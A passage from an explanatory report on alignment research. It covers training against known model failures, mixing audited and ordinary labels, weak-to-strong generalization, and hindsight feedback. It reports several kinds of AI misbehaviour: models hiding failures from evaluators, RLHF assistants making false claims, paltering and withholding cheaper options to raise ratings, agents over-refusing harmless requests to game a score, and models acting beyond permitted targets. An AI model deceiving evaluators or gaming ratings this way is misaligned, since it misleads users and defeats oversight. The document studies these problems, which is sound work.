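Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents optimized the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues rejected models that became measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also tested the methods on a benchmark withheld from the agents, and with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult conversations to provoke bad behavior.

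For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved most of the Petri results. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

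Earlier in the year, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, also used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

Higher-scoring methods did not generally use more data. Typical training sets ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. Power-seeking was the only failure where higher-scoring methods clearly tended to use more. The methods also differed in other ways, so adding data to a fixed method might still help.

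The training method seemed to matter more than the choice of data, at least for sycophancy. When agents could only train a model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap using data they were free to construct and 6.0 percent using public data. Allowing them to also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised the figure to 18.7 percent, and removing all restrictions on the method raised it to 26.4 percent. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model.

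Carefully constructed examples can also make it harder for a model to learn the wrong distinction. More than half of the methods used matched pairs, which differ only in the feature that should change the answer. One method against deception paired prompts that were identical except that one contained a true claim and the other a false one. A model can't fit such a dataset by resisting every claim a user makes, so it has to respond to whether the claim is true.

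Corrections developed using one benchmark did not carry over well to others. Agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and saw scores from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0 percent on a second benchmark for the same failure. On a third, the model got worse, and the gap widened by 11.9 percent.

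The agents still took shortcuts when given a broader target. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, they tried to correct ten failures together. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on the combined safety score, while the best version that passed all the checks reached 21.6. Chen and colleagues rejected the higher-scoring version because it refused too many harmless requests. Such refusals were a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Chen and colleagues caught the problem because they had expected it and set up a check for it.

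The approach may also work on stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already been trained on some alignment data. After training on these examples, the model scored 65 percent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Training Tülu 3, an open model, took about 300,000 preference pairs, though it had broader aims than correcting these ten failures.

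These successes are compatible with the failures found by Williams and colleagues, who kept rewarding the fault as they added safety data. Chen and colleagues trained against known faults and then measured the result. They did not test whether their corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the old behavior might return if evaluators kept rewarding it.

### Someone has to know about the failure

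The optimists' case is strong for failures that researchers have found and can measure. But the people who built these benchmarks already had information that ordinary evaluators may lack. A hallucination benchmark, for example, records whether the source supports each claim. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would have nothing to optimize against if a failure were unknown. A failure can lack a benchmark because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

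Broad audits may not find rare failures either. For its larger open models, the study checked each version in 548 simulated conversations. If a failure occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, an audit of that size has about a 5 percent chance of including it. Conversations designed to provoke bad behavior can improve the odds, but the designers need some idea of what might provoke it.

Anthropic ran into this limit with its own models. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, the company wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It learned how serious the problem was from the incidents, and has since added tests for the behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic can now measure that failure and train against it.

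## Adding labels from better-informed evaluators

Developers who suspect that evaluators are missing information can pay some of them to investigate. In the clean-log example, an auditor could open the machine and check whether the software runs before comparing two episodes. This produces an informed label, meaning one from an evaluator who has seen the facts that evaluators normally miss. Audits are slow and expensive, so developers usually have to combine a few informed labels with many ordinary ones. Some work is also too difficult for anyone to audit.

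### Mixing audited and ordinary labels

Evaluators who read only the log prefer a hidden failure to a reported error in 84.6 percent of comparisons. Auditors, who know what happened, prefer it in 26.9 percent. Suppose a developer pools both kinds of label without marking them, and auditors supply a share $q$. The hidden failure then wins in a share of comparisons equal to

$$0.269q + 0.846(1 - q)$$

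The hidden failure wins less than half the time, and training discourages hiding, only when auditors supply more than about 60 percent of these comparisons ($q > 0.60$). If they supply 10 percent, the hidden failure still wins 79 percent of the time, and its advantage in the reward model's scores falls only from 1.7 to 1.3. Auditors have to supply a majority because they prefer the reported error less strongly than ordinary evaluators prefer the clean log.

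A small share of audited labels helps more when ordinary labels are uninformative than when they are wrong. When they are uninformative, ordinary evaluators split evenly between a success and a hidden failure, so any share of audited labels gives the success a majority.

If the developer marks the audited labels, the learner can ignore the rest. With about 15 audited comparisons between a hidden failure and a reported error, the share favoring the hidden failure would typically be two standard errors below one half. The same 15 labels would have almost no effect if they were mixed, unmarked, with thousands of ordinary ones. But a learner that ignores the ordinary labels loses whatever they correctly record, such as which answers people find clear. It could instead keep the ordinary labels and correct for what the evaluators who gave them believed. But the developer would have to know those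 beliefs, and Lang and colleagues proved that even then the labels can fit more than one true return.

Even with labels from better-informed evaluators, a reward model that receives only the log has to give the same score to a success and a hidden failure with identical logs. To score them differently, it needs the full list of commands or some other record in which the two episodes differ.

Developers may know who supplied each label without knowing who was well informed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained a strong model on the outputs of several weaker models while adjusting how much weight each received. The strong model typically gave the most weight to the best weaker model, without being given information about which one was best. In the clean-log example, however, most evaluators would make the same mistake, so a model would need some knowledge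 of its own to give the auditors' labels more weight.

*Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a filter that predicts whether each label from a weak model is reliable. The strong model then learns only from the weak model's labels that pass the filter. The filter makes its predictions from the weak model's internal activations, and developers have nothing comparable for human evaluators.

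### Splitting a budget between cheap and good labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how best to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and weak ones. They priced a correct label at 1 dollar and a weak label at 10 cents. The weak labels came from a language model with half a billion parameters. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives its best average accuracy on three sets of yes-or-no questions about everyday reasoning and reading comprehension, where guessing would score 50 percent.

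| Budget (dollars) | Accuracy | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a slightly larger set of five tasks, weak labels alone were best for budgets up to 64 dollars, a mixture was best between 256 and 512 dollars, and correct labels alone were best from 1,024 dollars. The shares in the table are shares of the labels, not of the budget. At these prices, weak labels take up a little under half the budget when they make up 90 percent of the dataset, and about 4 percent when they make up 30 percent.

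Mallen and Belrose attribute the pattern to diminishing returns. Weak labels are right often enough to push the model in the right direction, so a developer with little money does best by buying many of them. Once the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, another dollar is better spent on a correct label.

This reasoning holds only if cheap labels are right more often than wrong. They are usually wrong for comparisons between a hidden failure and a reported error, so buying more of them makes the model worse. A set of labels could be 90 percent accurate overall and still favor the wrong answer in almost every case that involves a hidden failure.

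Choosing which cases to audit can also help. In one variant, Mallen and Belrose trained the model on weak labels and then bought correct labels for the questions it was least certain about. With 257 dollars, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. In the clean-log example, the method would send auditors the comparisons between successes and hidden failures, where ordinary labels split evenly. It would tend to skip comparisons between hidden failures and reported errors, where the model is fairly confident and wrong.

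Larger models may need fewer good labels. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what the larger 70B version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92 percent accuracy with 10 labels, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepts. However, MMLU may be unusually easy for a model that has already been through OpenAI's training.

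These results come from questions with known answers. Mallen and Belrose note that a correct label for their intended tasks, such as finding subtle security holes in complex software, would cost orders of magnitude more than a dollar. They did not test what it takes to make a model more than 99 percent reliable.

### When nobody can audit the case

A developer who audits a random sample of episodes can expect the model to do about as well on similar episodes that nobody audited. That expectation doesn't extend to failures the auditor would also miss, such as a flaw buried in a million lines of unfamiliar code. To avoid those failures, the model has to generalize from cases people can judge to cases they can't.

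*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center, describes the central difficulty with an example. An AI system guards a diamond while a person watches through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system might know the diamond is gone, but the person would see nothing wrong.

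Suppose a developer trains the system to answer questions about the diamond. Let $k(x)$ be the answer to question $x$ that the system knows to be true, and let $h(x)$ be the answer a person would give. Training could produce a model that reports $k(x)$ or one that predicts $h(x)$. If the training data contain only questions that people answered correctly, then $h(x) = k(x)$ for every example, and both models fit the data perfectly. A million more such examples would not distinguish the two models, because they give different answers only when people are wrong, as with the picture.

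Mistakes in the labels favor a model that predicts people's answers over one that gives true answers. If people answer 1 percent of 10,000 questions incorrectly, the true answers differ from 100 of the labels, while a model that predicts people's answers can match them all.

Audits help because they supply correct labels in cases where ordinary evaluators would be wrong. A model that predicts what someone would conclude from the log alone fits these labels badly, but one that predicts what an auditor would conclude fits them well. That model will still label a failure as a success whenever the auditor would miss the failure. Better-informed evaluators reduce the number of cases where predicting the evaluator's conclusion differs from predicting the actual outcome, but they don't remove the ambiguity in the remaining cases.

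The argument does not predict which model training will produce, because that depends on which is easier to learn given what the model already knows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives a reason for optimism. A model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so labels only have to bring out this knowledge, and flawed ones may be enough. But a model trained on human writing has also learned much about what people say and believe, which may make it easy to learn to predict the evaluators' judgments instead.

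### What strong models learn from weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues tested this optimism by letting a weak model stand in for the human evaluator. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels and checked its answers against the correct ones. For comparison, they also trained the large model directly on correct labels, which gave its "strong ceiling". They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

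$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling performance} - \text{weak performance}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment, an old image classifier, AlexNet, identified 56.6 percent of images correctly. A stronger vision model reached 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels and 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels. Its PGR was therefore $7.6/18.3$, or about 0.42.

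The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero for the weakest supervisors and above 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size.

The results were worst for reward modeling, the task most relevant to RLHF. The weak model labeled comparisons from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The student usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. Burns and colleagues do not know why this task was harder, but they conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that exceed human ability. The "correct" labels in this task were people's preferences, so even a PGR of 1 would have reproduced any blind spots those people had.

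Burns and colleagues could improve the results on language tasks by encouraging the student to trust itself. They replaced each weak label with a mixture of the label and the student's own verdict:

$$\text{target}(x) = (1 - \lambda)\, w(x) + \lambda\, \hat{s}(x)$$

Here $w(x)$ is the probability that the weak supervisor gives to "true", and $\hat{s}(x)$ is 1 if the student leans toward "true" and 0 otherwise. For the largest students, $\lambda$ rose to 0.75 during training. If the supervisor gives a statement a 30 percent chance of being true and the student leans toward "true", the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1$, or about 0.83, so training reinforces the student's answer over the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, training on these targets raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

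For reward modeling, they instead began by training the student to predict the text of the answers, ignoring which ones people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. The PGR reached 30 to 40 percent when they also stopped training at the best point, but they needed correct labels to find that point.

Students began to copy their supervisors' errors before they had seen every example once, so it matters when training stops. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose and then fell. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points. A developer with a small set of audited examples could use them to decide when to stop training, even if there were too few to train on.

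In theory, a student with unlimited weak labels imitates its supervisor perfectly, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) falls to zero. A student outperforms its supervisor only when something prevents it from learning the supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews work that connects the student's gain over the supervisor to how badly it fits the supervisor's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations based on differences in the two models' capacity, constraints during training, and early stopping. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error and also advises against training too long. More labels from the same weak source could therefore reduce the gain.

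### Are weak models like people with blind spots?

A weak model and an uninformed person make mistakes for different reasons. The small models in these experiments read the same questions as their students but lacked the ability to answer them. Someone who reads a clean log may be very capable but lacks a fact. This person makes a mistake by following a simple rule, "trust clean logs", and other evaluators make the same mistake.

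Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. A student could become much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but barely improved on them when it could reproduce the errors exactly. Students also learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest questions than when they came from a weak model.

In the experiment closest to the worry that a model will learn to predict what people would say, the researchers wrote the weak supervisor's verdict into each prompt and asked the student for its own answer. The student could then predict its supervisor perfectly by copying, and it lost almost all of its improvement over the supervisor. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the method that encourages disagreement.

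In the main experiments, by contrast, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did. This may be because the models had never learned to predict a small language model's errors. They have had far more practice at predicting people, so they may copy human errors more readily. Burns and colleagues point out that their results may also be too optimistic because the models' original training text probably included similar questions with answers written by capable people. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out. The experiment with AlexNet avoided this problem because the student had never seen labeled images.

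Human evaluators can use tools to investigate a difficult case, but the weak models in the experiments labeled each example without them. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the comparison directly by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. They did not train any policy on the resulting reward models, so they did not test whether overoptimization would undo the gains.

When a developer chooses evaluators, the kind of errors they make can matter more than the number. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that the best supervisor for a student depends on which errors the student inherits. Weighting supervisors by their own errors can be worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, a careless auditor who mislabels 20 percent of episodes at random could be a better teacher than a careful log reader who mislabels 5 percent, if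 all of the log reader's errors are on hidden failures.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Developers can avoid wrong labels by using only cases that people can judge reliably. They then have to hope for easy-to-hard generalization, in which the model applies what it has learned to harder cases. Since people are right about all the training examples, the argument from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies in full.

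Burns and colleagues also ran early tests of this by training models on chess puzzles that people find easy, rated below a cutoff that they varied between 800 and 1,300. The training improved average performance over all puzzles, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or more. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, the trained models did no better than the same models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

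On language tasks, they defined a question's difficulty by how large a model had to be to answer it consistently. Models trained on harder questions were generally more accurate, even though all the training sets were the same size and had only correct labels. Large models trained on easy questions still often did well.

The results looked better when GPT-4 judged which questions were easy. Models trained on only the easiest 30 or 50 percent did very well on the rest. Burns and colleagues call these results preliminary because noise in GPT-4's ratings may have put some difficult questions in the easy set.

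### Labels from the model itself

If the model already knows the answer, developers might do without evaluators' labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a dataset by looking for the set of labels that made the most sense together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a set of labels $D$ the score

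$$U(D) = c \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; \text{all the other labels}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is high if the model can confidently predict each label $y_i$ from the others. The penalty $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem as correct, and $c$ sets the balance between the sum and the penalty. Without the penalty, the search could end with the same label on every example. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then adds or revises labels one at a time. It always accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, so that it can recover from early mistakes.

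For example, the model could label "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true and "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code" as false. Each label makes the other easier to predict, because both fit the same idea of harmlessness. The researchers then trained models on the labels this search produced.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | People | Trained on the model's own labels |
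|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 78.1% | Not tested | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | Not tested | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | Not tested | 65.5% (model trained on their labels) | 68.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 60% (their own accuracy) | 79.7% |

The last task is the most relevant here because people are bad at it. Five people labeled pairs of blog posts and were right only 60 percent of the time, while the model's own labels worked nearly as well as correct ones. The posts contained enough information to label them more accurately, but people could not use it.

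The same researchers built a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet from 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labeled itself. They used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus then scored this assistant about as highly, on average, as one trained with production-quality human labels. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. These scores come from one reward model, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with verified outcomes.

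The method works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model, so evaluators still have to supply any unusual values themselves. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When they asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference, its labels were no more accurate than chance.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for both the successes and this failure. Labels are coherent when the pretrained model can describe them briefly, so searching for coherent labels favors rules that are simple for the model. This helps if the truth is the simplest rule. But "what most people would believe" may also be a simple rule for a model trained on human writing.

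Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested elicitation methods on data where something other than truth stands out. They took pairs of math solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. When the task was to identify true statements from a fact-checking website, nearly all methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leanings better than their accuracy.

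Rare failures were also a problem. One task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the examples available for training were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75.

A method that ignored those examples did better. It trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, using labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. On the commands, the classifier scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. What it learned from comparing numbers therefore transferred surprisingly well, though not reliably.

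The methods also did not distinguish questions without a definite answer from other questions. They assigned about as much confidence to verdicts on political opinions as to verdicts on math. Combining several methods helped in some cases, but no combination worked reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, the weak-to-strong methods of Burns and colleagues, or the coherence search itself. They did test a method that uses less compute than the coherence search and produces labels of similar accuracy.

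Developers would most want these methods for work that nobody can label, where a failure could go unnoticed. Even when there are too few informed labels for training, developers can use them to test a method. With 100 audited episodes, a developer could estimate the method's overall accuracy with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But a random sample of that size could easily miss a rare failure.

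## Collecting feedback after the outcome is known

An auditor can only report facts that already exist. Even an expert who rated the traveler's plan before departure could only guess whether it left enough time to change terminals. Such a rating is foresight feedback, which evaluators give before they know the consequences of an output. With hindsight feedback, the evaluator sees real or simulated consequences before judging.

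### How advice raises its own rating

A rating given in advance contains a forecast, and the forecast often rests on the very answer that the evaluator is rating. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only affordable one lacks it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1 to the shopper, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest assistant explains the problem, and the shopper leaves with nothing. Another assistant claims that the television has 8K. If the shopper is 90 percent sure that this is true, the purchase looks worth

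$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the shopper prefers the false claim to the honest answer in 69 percent of comparisons. After the television arrives, the same shopper would prefer the false claim in 27 percent. Collecting more ratings at the end of the conversation would only measure the 69 percent more precisely.

The shopper's bad forecasts do little harm if the assistant's answer can't change them, because the shopper overrates every assistant equally. But training goes wrong when some answers raise the shopper's expectations more than others, because it rewards those that raise them most.

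Lang and colleagues studied evaluators who don't see part of what has already happened. Here, evaluators lack facts about what will happen later, and many of those facts will become known without an audit.

### Simulating the outcome before asking for a rating

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice can hurt them. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), researchers at Princeton University proposed simulating the outcome instead. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the paper in its conference findings in July 2026. The method produces each preference label in four steps.

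1. Advice: a customer asks an assistant which of several products meets a requirement, and the assistant replies.
2. Decision: the customer chooses a product, or decides to buy nothing.
3. Outcome: a world model, meaning a model that predicts consequences, works out what happens next, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
4. Rating: an evaluator who knows both the conversation and the outcome compares this assistant's service with another's.

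The developer then trains the assistant on these comparisons as in ordinary RLHF. People could act as the customer and evaluator, but in the main training experiments Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, world model and evaluator, so the training labels came from a language model.

The researchers checked this judge against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. The judge's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority in only 74 percent of scenarios would still match all ten about once in 20 attempts.

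The difference between the two kinds of feedback is easiest to see in symbols. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the state of the world, including which products have 8K. Let $U(s, z)$ be the value the customer can expect by acting on $z$ when the world is in state $s$. In simplified form, the two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \sum_s b(s \mid z)\, U(s, z), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \sum_s w(s)\, U(s, z)$$

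Here $b$ is the customer's belief about the world, and $w$ is the world model's. Advice changes $z$, which affects the foresight value by changing both what the customer does and what the customer expects to result. It affects the hindsight value only by changing what the customer does. An assistant can therefore raise its hindsight score by improving the customer's decision, but not by making a bad decision look good.

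### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

The argument does not need an accurate world model. Return to the shopper and the unsuitable television, and suppose that the simulator wrongly shows it as suitable in a share $e$ of cases. The shopper then prefers the false claim to the honest answer 73 percent of the time if the simulator is wrong and 27 percent of the time if it is right. Overall, the false claim wins in a share of comparisons equal to

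$$0.73e + 0.27(1 - e) = 0.27 + 0.46e$$

The false claim wins less than half the time as long as the simulator is right more often than wrong. If the simulator's error rate is 20 percent, the false claim wins 36 percent of the time, so training discourages it.

The result depends on keeping the conversation away from the simulator. If the simulator were given the conversation and treated the false claim as true, it might show the television as suitable in 90 percent of cases. The false claim would then win 68 percent of the time, almost as often as with foresight feedback. For this reason, *RLHS* suggests leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, and argues that the assistant then has no incentive to distort the simulation, even if the simulation uses the assistant's own world model.

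This argument rules out persuading the simulator, but an assistant can still exploit errors the simulator already makes. Suppose the simulator shows unsuitable televisions of one brand as suitable 70 percent of the time, but does so only 10 percent of the time for other brands. Falsely recommending a television of that brand would win 59 percent of comparisons against an honest answer, so training could teach the assistant to steer customers toward the brand. Running more simulations would not help, because the simulator's error rates would stay the same.

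The simulator should also stay fixed during training. If the same network were both assistant and simulator, and training updated it in both roles, it might get higher ratings by learning to predict more favorable outcomes. The evaluator also still remembers the conversation when giving the rating, so a charming assistant could get a higher rating than its advice deserves.

### Results in a simulated marketplace

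The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In the shopping task, each scenario offered three products from one of ten categories. Each product had eight features that the assistant could see but the customer could not. A description could leave a feature unspecified, in which case the honest answer was that the assistant didn't know.

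They measured true utility by what the customer bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. The score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the cheapest one scored 1 and one that cost twice as much scored 0.5.

For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons and kept 1,000 for validation. They trained one assistant on immediate judgments and another on "partial hindsight", which revealed limited information about the outcome. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with ratings and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy against a reward model.

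| Training method | Feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the assistant was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, customers gave it nearly perfect ratings even though they were worse off than with no assistant. Average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something that failed their requirement. During training, utility fell steadily as ratings rose. The gap between rating and utility was larger with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO optimizes harder against the evaluator's forecasts.

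Hindsight made utility positive under both methods. The weaker simulator gave almost the same result as the stronger one, as expected from the argument about inaccurate simulators. But the marketplace is an easy test of that argument. A short list of features determines whether a purchase was good, so even a 7-billion-parameter model can often simulate the outcome correctly.

A utility of 0.18 is better than it looks, because some scenarios had no suitable product and so a best possible score of 0. But the researchers also show a case where the assistant learned the wrong lesson from partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at 950 and 770 dollars. The assistant mentioned only the 950-dollar one and said that nothing else met the requirement. The customer bought it, for a true utility of $770/950$, or 0.81.

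The simulated outcome would show a dishwasher with adjustable racks but would not show the cheaper one. Partial hindsight corrects false claims about what the customer bought, but it leaves the alternatives hidden, so an assistant can still benefit from withholding them. The researchers also tried "oracle hindsight", which reveals all the information, and reported that ratings and utility then moved together.

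Ratings and utility also diverged in the restaurant and course tasks when the assistant learned from immediate feedback, and hindsight again raised utility. Some of the benefit carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On TrustLLM, a trustworthiness benchmark, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 44 percent accuracy on hallucination questions, compared with 43 percent after training on immediate feedback and 50 percent after training on hindsight. The benchmark's sycophancy score, where lower is better, changed much less, from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and to 0.667 with hindsight.

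### What shoppers thought before and after

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about the feature or the price. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

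| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for judging whether extra data helps. The immediate ratings hardly distinguished an assistant that helped people from one that misled most buyers. If the small difference in ratings is real, a developer would need about 3,200 ratings of each version to detect it reliably, and would then choose the worse assistant. The second ratings showed the difference between the assistants clearly with 100 people per version.

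Hindsight training also made the immediate ratings more informative. With the version trained on hindsight, people who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases. The researchers found no significant relationship for the other version. An honest assistant gives people accurate expectations, so their first impression is a better guide to the outcome.

The researchers used only ten scenarios and wrote the assistants' replies in advance, so the ten people who met the same assistant in the same scenario judged the same answers. The results are better evidence of how people respond to those answers than of how often each version produces them. The researchers report, however, that the advantage in utility was consistent across the scenarios. No one paid for a product or had to live with it, and the second rating came minutes after the first.

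### What immediate ratings did to the truth

*Machine Bullshit*, a second project from the same group, examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. The researchers reused the 1,200 shopping scenarios, changing only whether the assistant's information showed the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or unspecified in the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

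| Information available to the assistant | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three conditions were equally common, so the table also shows how much a customer could learn from the assistant's claim that the feature was present. Before RLHF, the information listed the feature as present in 73 percent of the cases where the assistant made this claim. After RLHF, this fell to 39 percent, slightly above the 33 percent a customer could have assumed without asking.

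The assistant might have become confused about the products, or it might have stopped reporting what its information showed. To separate these explanations, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts and took the probability of its first answer token as its belief, $p$. They compared this with its explicit claim, $y$, which was 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their Bullshit Index measures how weakly the two are related:

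$$\text{BI} = 1 - \big|r(p, y)\big|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model gives half the products a 90 percent chance of having a feature and the other half a 10 percent chance. If it claims the feature only for the first half, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four-fifths of the second half, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

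RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model still mostly represented the truth but no longer reliably reported it. This is more hopeful than if the model had become confused, because a model that still represents the facts can learn to report them from better labels. However, the probability of one token is an indirect measure of belief, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what guides its advice.

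RLHF also changed how the assistant misled people. Paltering (misleading with true statements) increased by 57.8 percentage points in the shopping conversations, and unverified claims increased by 55.6. Other things being equal, paltering lowered a customer's utility by an estimated 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterward, when it was more harmful than any other kind of misleading language measured. The utility estimates come from a regression, so conversations with paltering may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

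Adding a dataset that rewards factual accuracy may not fix immediate ratings, because of paltering. A sales pitch can pass every fact check and still lead the customer to the wrong product. Hindsight feedback can catch this because it comes after the customer has ended up with that product. *RLHS* compares hindsight feedback with immediate feedback, but not with immediate feedback plus an accuracy dataset, so how much such a dataset would help remains an open question.

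The counts of paltering and empty rhetoric are less certain than the counts of false claims in the table. A language model labeled the conversations, and people who did the same task hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the human majority verdict in 70 to 90 percent of cases. The increases were also much smaller outside the shopping task, about 8 to 10 points on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios.

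Such language can come from prompts as well as flawed ratings. When the researchers told assistants to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests, unverified claims rose by about 26 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Better labels for ordinary conversations might not prevent this. Asking models to reason before answering also increased empty rhetoric and paltering.

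### How far ahead an evaluator has to look

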